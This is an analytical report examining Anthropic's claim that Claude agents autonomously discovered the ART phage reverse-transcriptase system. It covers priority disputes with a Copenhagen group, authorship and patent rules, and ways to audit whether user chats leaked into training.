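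The biologists on the paper gave Anthropic the expertise to guide the agents closely, but their number is only weak evidence that it did so, because Anthropic would have needed molecular biologists for the experiments anyway. A better test would be to have a programmer with no training in biology write the prompt and see whether the agents still produce reports of the same quality.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agent used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. The search phase supports this, provided that the logs and the prompt are as Anthropic describes them. But Recul also quotes Sudre as saying that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". In the ART project, people directed that part of the work and did the experiments. It is also largely unfinished, since nobody knows what the system does. So even if Claude has done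 most of the work so far, its share of the total may end up being small.

Sudre and Finkelstein therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both see a machine working within a plan that people made, but they differ on whether choosing what to pursue within that plan counts as judgement. The session log of the agent that found the array would be the best evidence on that point.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose group in Copenhagen studies the same enzymes, has a stronger suspicion. According to Recul, he thinks the search probably drew on much more existing science, and more guidance from people, than "autonomous discovery" suggests. These two suggestions need different evidence.

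Claude had learned biology from other people's work, and the authors drew on what their field knew about RTs. Every discovery relies on prior knowledge, and reading the literature doesn't make a scientist's work less independent. Prior knowledge would reduce Claude's share of the credit only if it were specific enough to point towards the answer, such as a line in the harness telling agents to look for arrays of repeats beside RTs in jumbo phages.

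The suggestion that humans directed the work is more serious, and the table partly supports it. People directed the project as a whole more than the phrase "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" suggests. But Mestre's doubt is about the search, and the technical report flatly denies that anyone intervened in it. Mestre hasn't presented evidence that people steered the agents while they ran. Mestre also claims to have been first and so has a stake in the answer, as Anthropic does. The prompt, the harness and the timed logs would show who is right.

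*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes another objection, that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves instead of presenting them as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers. The comparison works for much of the ART search. A supercomputer could have compared the 1.9 billion clusters and scored the partner families, and nobody would have listed it as a discoverer. The comparison works less well for choosing what to examine, because a microscope doesn't decide which part of the slide to examine more closely. Claude seems to have acted as a tool in some steps and more like a junior researcher in others.

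### Why the byline cannot settle it

The technical report's title credits AI agents with the discovery, but the six names in its byline all belong to people. The main bodies that set standards for scientific publishing don't allow an AI system to be an author, so the byline would look the same whatever Claude had done, and it doesn't show that people did the work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many biomedical journals follow, has four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

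- making a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the paper or critically revising it;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The agents have a good case for meeting the first condition. They might meet the second if any of their text or revisions went into the paper. They fail the other two, because nobody can hold a language model to its approval or make it answer for a mistake. In 2023 the ICMJE added a statement that chatbots should not be authors, since they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

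The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position that year, partly because an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. Conflicts of interest matter for ART because all six authors work for the company that sells Claude. They can declare this so that readers can take it into account.

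According to Recul, the report appeared on bioRxiv on 11 October. That server treats authorship in the same way. Richard Sever, one of its founders, told *Nature* in January 2023 that only people should be listed, because authors take on legal responsibility for their work. The agent that noticed the repeats stopped running when its session ended, so a laboratory that found the array's RNAs were an artefact would write to Perry and Durrant, the two corresponding authors, who could then correct or withdraw the paper.

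Accountability is a sensible basis for a byline, but it makes the byline a poor record of who contributed what. An agent could do nine-tenths of a project and not be listed. In biology, the first author is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, and the last authors are usually the people who supervised. Peter Yoon is listed first on the ART report, but that doesn't show whether an agent did more of the hands-on work than he did, because the byline includes only people.

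Both the ICMJE and COPE ask authors to disclose what an AI system did, and the methods section is the usual place to describe tools that took part in the analysis. Many journals also ask for a statement of contributions based on CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualisation, software, formal analysis, investigation and supervision. CRediT is meant for human contributors, but its categories would also suit Claude's work. A statement could list Claude's programming under software and its search under investigation, and name the people who supervised each part. This would be much more useful than the title or the byline.

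Patent law also recognises only humans as inventors, though for different reasons. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be human. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance, which replaced its February 2024 guidance, treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. It applies the ordinary test of conception, under which an inventor is a person who forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. ART has not reached that stage. US law does not allow a patent on a natural DNA sequence just because someone has isolated it, so a patent would have to cover something people made from the system, such as an engineered editing tool, and nobody yet knows whether ART can be turned into one. If it can, the inventors will be the people who conceive of the tool, and Claude will not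 count as one for having noticed the array. If Claude conceived of the tool and no person did, nobody could be named as inventor. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to keep careful records of its scientists' contributions, even while its publicity emphasises how little they had to do.

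## Checking whether others had found the system first

A biologist could have known about the ART enzyme without noticing the repeats beside it, or noticed the repeats without connecting them to the partner gene. Each kind of prior knowledge would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first by a different amount. The table gives the earliest known date for each part.

| Part of the system | Who knew of it before Anthropic | First known publication |
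|---|---|---|
| The enzyme | Earlier researchers, according to Anthropic; Mestre's team from 2022, by his account | Before ART, according to Anthropic |
| The repeats beside it | Mestre's team by September 2025, by his account | Anthropic, 23 September 2026 |
| The whole system, with the partner gene | Mestre's team, by his account, with no date given | Anthropic, 23 September 2026 |

### The enzyme

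Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known, so its claim to be first concerns the array and the partner gene. In *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, Manney (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features".

In their abstract, however, Yoon and colleagues call ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs". The two statements are compatible, because an enzyme can already be known when its family is first proposed. Software scans new genomes in bulk and labels any protein that resembles a known RT, and the label can sit in a database for years before anyone looks at it. Somebody proposes a family later, after comparing many such proteins.

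Biologists had already done a lot of this sorting. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes*, a 2021 survey, discusses numbered classes of RTs of unknown function and a few RTs that fitted no class. It also points out that the genes around an RT can give clues to what it does. For example, two of the unknown classes tend to occur together. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, a 2025 paper, describes a large collection of bacterial RTs that specialists call the Unknown Group. Neither work is about ART, but they show that looking at an RT's neighbouring genes was normal practice well before Anthropic's agents did it.

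Mestre helped to build these catalogues. Consorcio Madroño, a network of university libraries in Madrid, lists his survey of defensive RTs, dated 24 June 2022, and a broader review of bacterial RTs among his publications. He was therefore already a specialist in these enzymes when, by his account, he came across the ones in jumbo phages.

### Mestre's account

Mestre's objection reached a wide audience through a *New York Times* article of 27 September, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that Mestre first encountered the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", and that he told the newspaper "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, summarising the same article in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan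 enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, reports that the team had worked on the enzymes and related molecules for four years without publishing its findings.

Mestre's remark about the repeats is the most useful for dating. He made it in late September 2026, so his team must have known of the repeats by September 2025. If he is right, they saw the repeats roughly half a year before Anthropic's life sciences group existed, and therefore before the agents' search, whatever its exact date.

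A stronger version of the claim appeared in Spain, in the summary of Martínez Ron (2026), *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas*, where Mestre maintains that he described the system in 2022. His team says that its findings on ART are unpublished, but a reader could easily conclude otherwise, because biologists usually use "described" for published accounts and Mestre did publish a large survey of RTs that year. Also, if he had known the whole system in 2022, "more than one year ago" would be an odd way to date the repeats. The statements fit best if the team found the enzymes in 2022 and noticed the repeats some time in the next three years.

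None of Mestre's quoted statements gives a date for the partner gene, though he does seem to include it in his claim. In an interview with Anadolu that appeared in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that ART corresponds to the jumbotrons, and that they involve the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. He made the same point to CNN, calling it "essentially the same finding". Recul, relaying CNN's report, mentions unpublished drafts of his doctoral dissertation and unpublished analyses of these systems. If the drafts discuss the partner gene, they could supply the date.

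The claim of "the same genes in the same viruses" is also easy to test. Genes and genomes in public databases have accession numbers, so Mestre and Anthropic could each list the ones they studied and compare the lists. If the lists matched completely, with the array and the partner gene marked in both, "essentially the same finding" would be a fair description. If both lists had the enzymes but Mestre's lacked the partner gene, that gene would be Anthropic's addition. The lists could also overlap only in part, since ART is a large family and two groups searching different databases would probably collect different members.

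As of 16 October, according to Sabah, the team had still not made its findings public.

### What other specialists knew

Bot Mutiny quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, as telling *The New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems." It is unclear from the remark which systems he meant. His laboratory works on retrons, bacterial RTs that copy a non-coding RNA encoded beside them, so he may have meant RTs with neighbouring RNAs in general. He may also have meant the RTs of jumbo phages, or ART with its array and partner gene.

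Only the last meaning would seriously damage Anthropic's claim. If several laboratories had seen the array and left it for later, Claude's find would only have been the first to be written up, which is a much smaller achievement. Scientists often know things they haven't published, because a curiosity with no known function is hard to turn into a paper. Shipman could clarify which meaning was intended by naming one other group that knew of the repeats and saying roughly when it knew.

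Feng Zhang's reaction, however, is mild evidence that the finding was not already common knowledge in the field. Zhang, who has worked on both bacterial RTs and phage repeat arrays, called it "genuinely intriguing" after reading Anthropic's paper. A specialist would be less likely to say that about something well known, although people sometimes find familiar puzzles intriguing too.

Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had previously found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found". The remark, as Bot Mutiny relays it, doesn't name the paper. Amodei may have meant *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024), but that is a guess. The paper lists two Stanford departments among its authors' affiliations, but most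 of the others are at MIT and the Broad Institute, so few people would call the group a Stanford team.

The paper is a useful comparison even if Amodei meant another one. It concerns DRT2, a defence that Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia also studied. In DRT2, an RT gives the infected cell a new gene. The RT binds a folded non-coding RNA encoded next to it and repeatedly copies part of that RNA into DNA, producing tandem repeats. The join between one repeat and the next completes the gene, which codes for a toxic protein.

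DRT2 and ART therefore share an RT, a non-coding RNA from the neighbouring DNA, and tandem repeats. In DRT2 the enzyme makes the repeats during an infection, whereas in ART they are already in the genome and the phage makes RNAs from them. DRT2 also protects bacteria from phages, while ART belongs to phages. Anyone who knew about DRT2 would have had good reason to take repeats near an RT seriously, but would not have known about ART from it. If Amodei's Stanford system turns out to have a ready-made array beside its RT, it would be a much closer precedent.

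### Anthropic's reply and the second version of the paper

Anthropic replied to Mestre that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre agrees that his team had not published.

The reply makes a narrower claim than the original announcement. A literature search can't rule out that someone noticed the system earlier and told nobody, so Anthropic could at most support "first to report", not "first to notice". The word "appears" in "appears to be the first to notice" partly allows for this.

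The authors could have addressed the matter when they posted their paper on bioRxiv. Recul dates the posting to 11 October, and the paper's identifier is dated 5 October, presumably when the authors submitted it. Both dates are more than a week after Mestre's objection appeared in *The New York Times*. Recul's description of the bioRxiv version gives the same search scale as the September report.

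Anyone comparing the two versions should look first at three places:

- The abstract, where "novel family" is the main claim of novelty. The authors could keep it without contradicting Mestre, because an unpublished family is still new to the literature.
- The references for earlier work on the enzyme. A new citation to a Stanford paper would probably identify the system Amodei had in mind.
- The discussion and acknowledgements, where authors sometimes mention that another group has told them of similar unpublished results. They normally need that group's permission.

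Leaving Mestre out wouldn't be misconduct, because authors have to cite relevant published work but can't cite an analysis they haven't seen. Still, a short note that another group reports having found the same system would have been courteous and would have taken Anthropic little effort.

bioRxiv keeps every version that authors post there, so later changes will be easy to trace. The September report is on Anthropic's own website, where the company can replace the file, and anyone interested in the original wording should keep a copy.

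### How science assigns priority

Scientists usually give priority to whoever first makes a finding public. The American sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote the classic 1957 study of priority disputes, treated recognition as a scientist's reward for contributing to common knowledge. On that view, someone who keeps a result private has not yet earned the reward. A publication is also easier to verify than a memory of having noticed something, because it has a date and a fixed text.

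By this rule Anthropic has priority for ART, because its technical report of 23 September is the first known public description of the array and the partner gene. The report doesn't need peer review to establish priority, since biologists increasingly accept a preprint's date as evidence of who came first. If Mestre publishes later, he will have to cite Anthropic's report, however long his team has known about the system.

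Scientists don't apply the rule mechanically, though. The best-known exception is the theory of natural selection, for which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both received credit. In 1858 Wallace sent Darwin an essay containing the idea, which Darwin had worked on for about 20 years without publishing. Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear Wallace's essay together with extracts from an essay Darwin had written in 1844 and part of a letter he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857. Other people had seen Darwin's texts before Wallace wrote his essay, so nobody had to take Darwin's word for the dates.

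Credit for CRISPR was shared less generously. Virginijus Šikšnys, a Lithuanian biochemist, submitted a paper in April 2012 showing that researchers could direct the protein Cas9 to cut chosen DNA. The journal *Cell* rejected it, and it appeared elsewhere in September. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier submitted their work to *Science* in June, and the journal published it within weeks. Šikšnys shared the 2018 Kavli Prize with them, but the 2020 Nobel Prize went only to Doudna and Charpentier. Specialists remember the other contributors, but the largest rewards tend to go to those who publish first.

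Sternberg's laboratory and Wilkinson and colleagues independently worked out how the bacterial RT DRT2 makes its new gene, and *Science* published both papers in October 2024. Neither group had to prove that the other had copied or concede that its own work was worthless. Some journals have policies that make it easier to publish independent discoveries. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has given researchers six months after a competitor's paper appears to submit their own, and its editors don't hold the loss of novelty against them.

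Such a policy could help the Copenhagen team, whose four years of work may well contain more than the observation that Anthropic published. If the team has shown that the enzyme is active, or what the system does for the phage, it can still be the first to report that.

### Evidence that would establish Mestre's claim

Mestre is a specialist in these enzymes, and his account is specific and plausible, but so far it rests on his own statements. To support it, he needs documents with dates he couldn't easily have altered and contents that match ART closely enough to count as the same system.

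Until March 2013, US patent law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so rival inventors had to prove when they had made the invention. They needed independent support for their own testimony, such as a notebook page that a witness had signed at the time. The same standard would work well for checking whether others had found the ART system first.

| Evidence | What it could show | Weakness |
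|---|---|---|
| Sequence files with the array and both genes marked | The whole system, in named phages | File dates on a personal computer are easy to change |
| Earlier versions of the dissertation stored online | What the team understood, and when | A draft may mention the enzyme but not the array |
| Messages between colleagues | That several people knew of the repeats | Informal descriptions can be vague |
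| A poster, talk or progress report | That people outside the team knew | The team may have left out its best findings |
| An order for synthetic DNA copied from an ART region | That the team planned experiments on it | It may cover only one gene |

The team probably has some of these records. Sabah reports that the team kept its project files in Google Drive and exchanged messages on Slack, and both services record dates on their own servers. Mestre's dated conversations with Claude would be particularly persuasive, because Anthropic would have had no reason to backdate them in his favour.

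A document from before the spring of 2026 that described the enzyme, the array and the partner gene together would establish that Mestre's team had found ART first. A document describing only the enzyme and the array would establish most of that claim. A 2022 document describing only the enzyme would add little, because Anthropic already accepts that others had identified it.

If the team doesn't want to release unpublished work to win an argument, it could show the documents in confidence to an outside expert, who would confirm the dates and compare the genes with those in Anthropic's report. The simplest solution would be for the team to publish its own paper with the dated records. This wouldn't take formal priority away from Anthropic, but later authors would have good reason to credit both groups.

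### Why coming second does not settle how Claude got there

If the documents exist and show everything Mestre says, Claude would not have been the first to notice the array, and Anthropic would have to withdraw that sentence. But this alone wouldn't show how the agent came to notice it. The British philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who proves a known theorem without having seen the proof is original in the first sense, and Claude could have been original in the same way with ART.

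Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, offers a precedent. Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* features José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, who had made a surprising discovery that the system later proposed. Because the scientists already had their result when they posed the question, nobody had to argue about priority, and they could treat the system's answer as a test of its reasoning. The ART search might have served as a similar test if Anthropic and the Copenhagen team had known about each other beforehand.

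In the Google case, critics later pointed out that an earlier paper from the Imperial group contained an important part of the answer, so Google's system had less to work out than people first thought. Published fragments could have helped Claude in the same way. If Shipman is right that many specialists knew of these systems, traces of that knowledge may exist in conference abstracts, theses or the supplementary tables of papers on other topics, and a language model could have learned from them without a leak.

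An earlier paper describing the array would disprove Anthropic's claim to be first. It would also cast doubt on whether Claude had worked the system out for itself, since the model might have read the paper. Unpublished work would leave Anthropic with formal priority, and Claude couldn't have learned of it from the literature. The main remaining route would be the team's own private use of Claude.

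Mestre told Anadolu that he couldn't say for certain whether Claude had relied on his unpublished research. He said that even if it had not, he would call the work AI-assisted science and not a fully autonomous discovery, because Anthropic gave the agents a narrow problem and a dataset that experts had already processed. That objection does not depend on whether the Copenhagen team found the system first.

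## Checking whether Claude could have learned of it from a user

Mario Rodríguez Mestre's team in Copenhagen regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with it. Bot Mutiny quotes his concern, first reported by *The New York Times*, that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". If so, the agent may have noticed the ART repeats partly because of Mestre's conversations with Claude.

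### What Mestre has alleged

Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, published on 28 September, reports that Mestre had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and believed his team had given them important findings about the enzyme. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or had been partly guided by his team's work. He said only that it was important to raise the possibility.

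He gave more detail in October, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*. He had used Claude heavily, including for scientific analyses and conversations about unpublished work. Extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held the team's projects. Claude could therefore have read things that nobody typed into a chat, but access alone doesn't show that it did.

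In the same interview he said he couldn't tell whether Claude had drawn on any of this, and he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. The headline of Martínez Ron's article says he suspects that AI has stolen his ideas, but his quoted remarks don't go that far. He claims only that a leak was possible and that someone should look into it.

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Mestre has also decided to stop using Claude despite Anthropic's denial. Martínez Ron quotes him recommending that others look for alternatives. Stopping is a sensible precaution for someone with unpublished results, but it isn't evidence of a leak. He should export his conversations before closing any account, because deleting them would destroy some of the best evidence for either side.

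### Training on user chats

When Claude reads a draft in a conversation, the text stays in that conversation or in a memory tied to that user's account. The model doesn't change, so agents working for someone else would have no access to the draft. The information could reach them through the model only if Anthropic put the chat, or something made from it, into the data for a later round of training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and every copy of the new model has the same weights.

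A model would probably retain little from a passing remark in one chat. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text is repeated more often in the data, and when the prompt contains more of the original passage. Over three years of conversations, the same facts might have come up often enough for the model to memorize them. A company can also use chats in training without teaching the model to reproduce them, for example by having the model answer users' old questions and rewarding the better answers. The model might then learn that the DNA beside certain enzymes is worth examining, without being able to recite anything about the Copenhagen project.

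If Claude learned of the system from a user, Anthropic's training records would contain the chats or text derived from them, and the model might know unpublished details, such as the team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons". If an agent used that word in its log before the dispute became public, Anthropic would need to explain how the agent came up with it. The word wouldn't prove that Claude had learned of the system from a user, because it looks like a pun on "jumbo" and "retron" that someone else could have thought of. Its absence would be weaker evidence that Claude hadn't, since a model can absorb an idea without the name.

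Anthropic's biologists could also have influenced the training without seeing any chats. Anthropic says one team both trains Claude in biology and runs the experiments. If someone on that team had heard about the repeats from a colleague elsewhere and written a training exercise based on them, Claude could have learned where to look. Anthropic's statement about user transcripts doesn't address this possibility, but someone could check it by reading the exercises.

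### Staff reading chats

Someone at Anthropic could in principle have read about the repeats in a customer's chat and pointed the agents towards them. Under the company's privacy guidance, employees can't read conversations by default. Exceptions include chats that users submit as feedback and chats that safety staff review for rule violations. Internal access records should show whether anyone opened the Copenhagen team's conversations, and a hint based on those conversations would probably appear in the prompt or the harness.

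Anthropic says its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. That may not cover all of the technical report's six authors, since by Ilya Finkelstein's count four of them are senior molecular biologists. The statement would be clearer if it named all six, along with everyone else who worked on the prompt, the harness or the biology training.

Staff can also learn about chats indirectly. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude summarises conversations and sorts the summaries by topic, so that employees can study how people use the model without reading the chats. The system drops topics that too few accounts have discussed, so one laboratory's work on an obscure group of phage enzymes should not be visible in it.

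This route is the least plausible of those considered here. A scientist who already knew about the repeats would have little reason to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for them, except to hide that prior knowledge. Mestre has not alleged such fraud.

### Finding it online during the search

The agents could search the literature, so one of them might have found a trace of the Copenhagen work online. Unpublished research sometimes ends up there by accident, in a thesis repository or a folder of code that someone forgot to make private. Chats can also become public by accident. In September 2025 *Forbes* reported that Google's search results included hundreds of Claude conversations that users had shared by link. Web scraping could also have added a page like that to the training data, which would then include a user's chat even though Anthropic had never taken it from its own servers.

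This route should be easy to check, because the logs should contain every query the agents sent and every page they opened. In the published accounts, the agent searched the literature after it had noticed the array, so a page it found in that search couldn't have prompted the observation. But an agent in an earlier session might have found something and passed it on, so an auditor would need to search all 949 logs.

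The agents are very unlikely to have read the team's Google Drive or Slack. Extensions that give Claude access to these services work with one user's permission, and an agent running at Anthropic wouldn't have had Mestre's. Google's and Slack's access records could help confirm this.

In its denial, Anthropic does not mention online retrieval. The company says it knows of no published work describing ART, which implies that the literature search found none. But a stray draft or a shared chat might not count as published work.

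### Published papers in the training data

Claude almost certainly learned about bacterial RTs from published papers, possibly including Mestre's. This would be ordinary scholarship, unless one of them came close to describing ART itself.

An auditor could look for such a passage by searching the training data for the names of the phages. Finding one would make Claude's observation less original, but it would not support any complaint about private chats. Claude's observation could also match Mestre's work because both relied on the same data. Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that most of the genomic data behind his research came from public databases.

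### What Anthropic has denied

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". The company added that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The Turkish translation in Anadolu Ajansı has "users' input" instead of "user transcripts". The English is presumably the original, and is a little clearer, because a transcript includes Claude's replies as well as what the user typed.

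Checking the denial means comparing it with Anthropic's rules on customer data, which changed partway through the relevant period. On 28 August 2025 the company announced new terms for people with Free, Pro and Max accounts. These users had until 8 October, after an extension, to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions, and the notice's switch allowing this was on by default. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The permission covered new chats and old ones the user resumed.

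| Account and period | Could Anthropic train on the chats? | What the team would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, before the user accepted the new terms | Not by default, though feedback was an exception | Whether anyone rated a reply or sent feedback |
| Free, Pro or Max, afterwards | Yes, if the training setting was on | The setting, the date of acceptance and any resumed chats |
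| Team, Enterprise or Education | Not by default, with an exception for feedback | Whether the team really used this account for the work |
| API, through which other software calls Claude | Not by default, with the same exception | Which program sent the data, and under whose account |

The rules for Claude Code depend on which account the user signs in with. Anthropic sometimes revises its terms, so anyone checking a conversation from 2026 should use the version in force on the day of the conversation.

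The type of account therefore matters more than how much the team shared. In an interview with Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre described the extensions but not the accounts. If the university paid for a Team plan and everyone used it, the terms kept the chats out of training by default. But a doctoral student with a personal Pro subscription could have agreed to training by clicking through a notice. In the same interview, Mestre called for protections including explicit consent in place of unclear default options.

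Anthropic's guidance for consumer accounts excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless someone copies it into the conversation. But if Claude opened a draft through one of these services and summarized it, the summary would be part of the chat, and the guidance doesn't clearly exclude it from training.

Anthropic also didn't specify which model its denial covers. Yoon and colleagues name Mythos 5 as the model behind the search, but Anthropic's statement refers only to "Claude", the name of the whole product line. The company probably meant Mythos 5, since it was answering a question about ART. It can't have meant every Claude model, because the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 lists data from users who opted in among those models' training data.

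If the natural reading is right, Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without chats that it had asked millions of people for permission to use. That is possible, since a company can collect data long before using it or keep it for smaller models, but it is surprising enough to need an explanation. Whoever wrote the statement may have been thinking only of chats whose owners hadn't agreed to training. In that case, it would not rule out a leak from a consumer account with the training setting on.

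The published documents leave this gap open. Anthropic could close it by stating that no stage of Mythos 5's training used customer conversations, including those from users who had opted in, or text derived from them. The statement should also cover any other model the agents used during the campaign.

### Recognising the repeats and knowing where to look

The session log is the best available evidence that Claude recognised the array independently. An agent repeating something it remembered could have named the array without examining the sequence, or described features outside the part it had read. According to Yoon and colleagues, the agent read the DNA and recognised the repeats there, as an observer with no prior knowledge would.

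But the log starts after training has finished. Training can make a model more likely to open one file than another without leaving a memory it could describe. An agent with that inclination would still read the DNA, count the repeats and react as if they were new, which in a sense they would be, so the log would look almost the same with or without the inclination. Similarly, a person might half hear a remark at a conference and, a year later, feel that a particular gene is worth checking without remembering why.

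The agent's stated reason for opening the region would help a little. A high score from one of the campaign's own programs would adequately explain the choice. "This one looks interesting" would be a weaker explanation, because a model's account of why it chose something, like a person's, can be wrong.

Repeated runs would provide better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no exposure to the Copenhagen chats opened the DNA beside a jumbo-phage RT in one run out of ten, and an exposed model did so in five out of ten. An agent would then be five times as likely to open that DNA if a leak had occurred, so seeing it do so would multiply the odds of a leak by five, though they might still be low. If both models opened it equally often, the agent's choice of where to look would not be evidence of a leak.

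### What would settle the question

The team can check this most easily by listing every account it used, with each account's training setting and the dates of the relevant conversations. A chat matters only if it mentioned the system before Anthropic finished training Mythos 5. The team should look especially for the first mention of the repeats, since Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known. If the terms excluded every account with a relevant chat from training, a leak would mean that Anthropic had broken its own rules, and the suspicion would be much weaker.

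Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Mestre could ask Anthropic for a copy of his personal data and an explanation of what it uses the data for. He could ask specifically whether his conversations went into a training set. Anthropic would normally have a month to reply. If he worked through a university account, he might have to make the request through the university.

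An outside audit of the training data would be more conclusive. The auditor would search everything Anthropic used to train Mythos 5 for the account names, passages from the team's drafts and a few private labels. Stretches of phage DNA would be poor search terms because they also occur in public databases. Both sides could keep their material confidential, since the auditor would only need to publish the result.

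A search like this finds exact copies and close variants. It could miss a paraphrase that another model wrote from a chat, so the auditor would also have to trace the sources of Anthropic's synthetic training text. If neither check found anything, that would nearly settle the dispute over training.

Researchers can also test the model itself. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted random secrets in training data and measured whether a model had memorised them. They compared the probability the model gave the real secret with those it gave alternatives of the same form. If the real secret ranks *r*th by probability among *N* possibilities, its exposure is log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*. A secret that ranks first among 1,024 has an exposure of 10, and a model that had never seen it would rank it first about once in 1,024 tries.

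Mestre could choose details that remain unpublished, such as an internal gene label or an odd experimental result, and an independent expert could write false versions of each. These would have to be equally plausible, because a capable model might otherwise pick out the true one from its knowledge of biology. If Mythos 5 ranked the true version in the top tenth for each of five unrelated details, the odds of that happening by chance would be one in 100,000. Giving the same test to a model trained before the conversations would show how much a model could guess. If only Mythos 5 did well, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but a poor result would not rule out a learned inclination.

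Anthropic could also repeat the search with an earlier model whose training ended before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. The harness and prompt should be the same, and the agents should have no access to web pages from after the announcement, because ART is now widely discussed online. If the earlier model found the array in several of 20 runs, Claude didn't need the Copenhagen chats to find it. Mythos 5 might still have benefited from them, but the suspicion would be much weaker. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the earlier model might just be worse at biology. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by including other unusual systems in the test. If the earlier model found those about as often as Mythos 5 did and missed only ART, Mestre's suspicion would deserve much more weight.

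## Deciding whether the finding counts as a discovery

Even if an audit showed that Claude learned nothing from the Copenhagen team's chats and noticed the repeats on its own, biologists would still disagree about whether ART is a discovery, because nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic called it a discovery in the titles of both its post and its technical report. Critics object that an unexplained array shouldn't be called one yet.

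RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted this kind of argument more than a year earlier. The commentary describes AI-generated art as too subjective to convince most people that a machine is intelligent, and scientific discovery as a more promising test. The ART case suggests that discovery is somewhat subjective too, since people can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether to call the finding a discovery.

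### Where biologists set the bar

The objection that spread furthest came from Lucas Harrington, a biologist who co-founded the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences. He wrote on X that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery comes from working out what the system does. According to *Media Monitor*, the chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Harrington himself helped to find unusually small CRISPR enzymes in metagenomic data and then showed in the laboratory what they cut.

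Ease alone is a poor reason not to call a finding a discovery. Physicists credit Wilhelm Röntgen with discovering X-rays, though it took him no effort to notice an unexpected glow on a screen in 1895. But he then spent weeks testing what the rays could pass through before he announced them, and Harrington could fairly reply that this work earned him the credit.

Harrington also suggested that AI companies set the bar high now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This is a stricter standard than working out what a system does. If ART turned out to protect a phage from its rivals in some familiar way, showing this would explain the system without revealing a new mechanism. Many respectable discoveries in biology would also fail to meet this standard.

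A high bar for discovery has a practical argument in its favor, however. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI can generate hypotheses far faster than older methods, and that the excess could hinder science if nobody can verify them reliably at scale. The ART agents filed 19 reports in less than a day. One such campaign a week would produce nearly 1,000 reports a year, each describing something that looked new to an agent. If noticing something new were enough, Anthropic could announce discoveries much faster than its laboratory could check which were real.

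Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary. Recul quotes him as telling CNN that they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". The lack of a mechanism is the more serious gap, because most enzymes will never be used to edit genes and biologists still credit the people who found them. Engelhart had good reason to mention editing, though, because Dario Amodei had announced ART as a molecular machine that might be a new way to edit genes.

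Gustavo Sudre remarked that most of the work lies between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge. His remark fits either use of the word "discovery", because someone can call ART a discovery and still agree that most of the work is to come.

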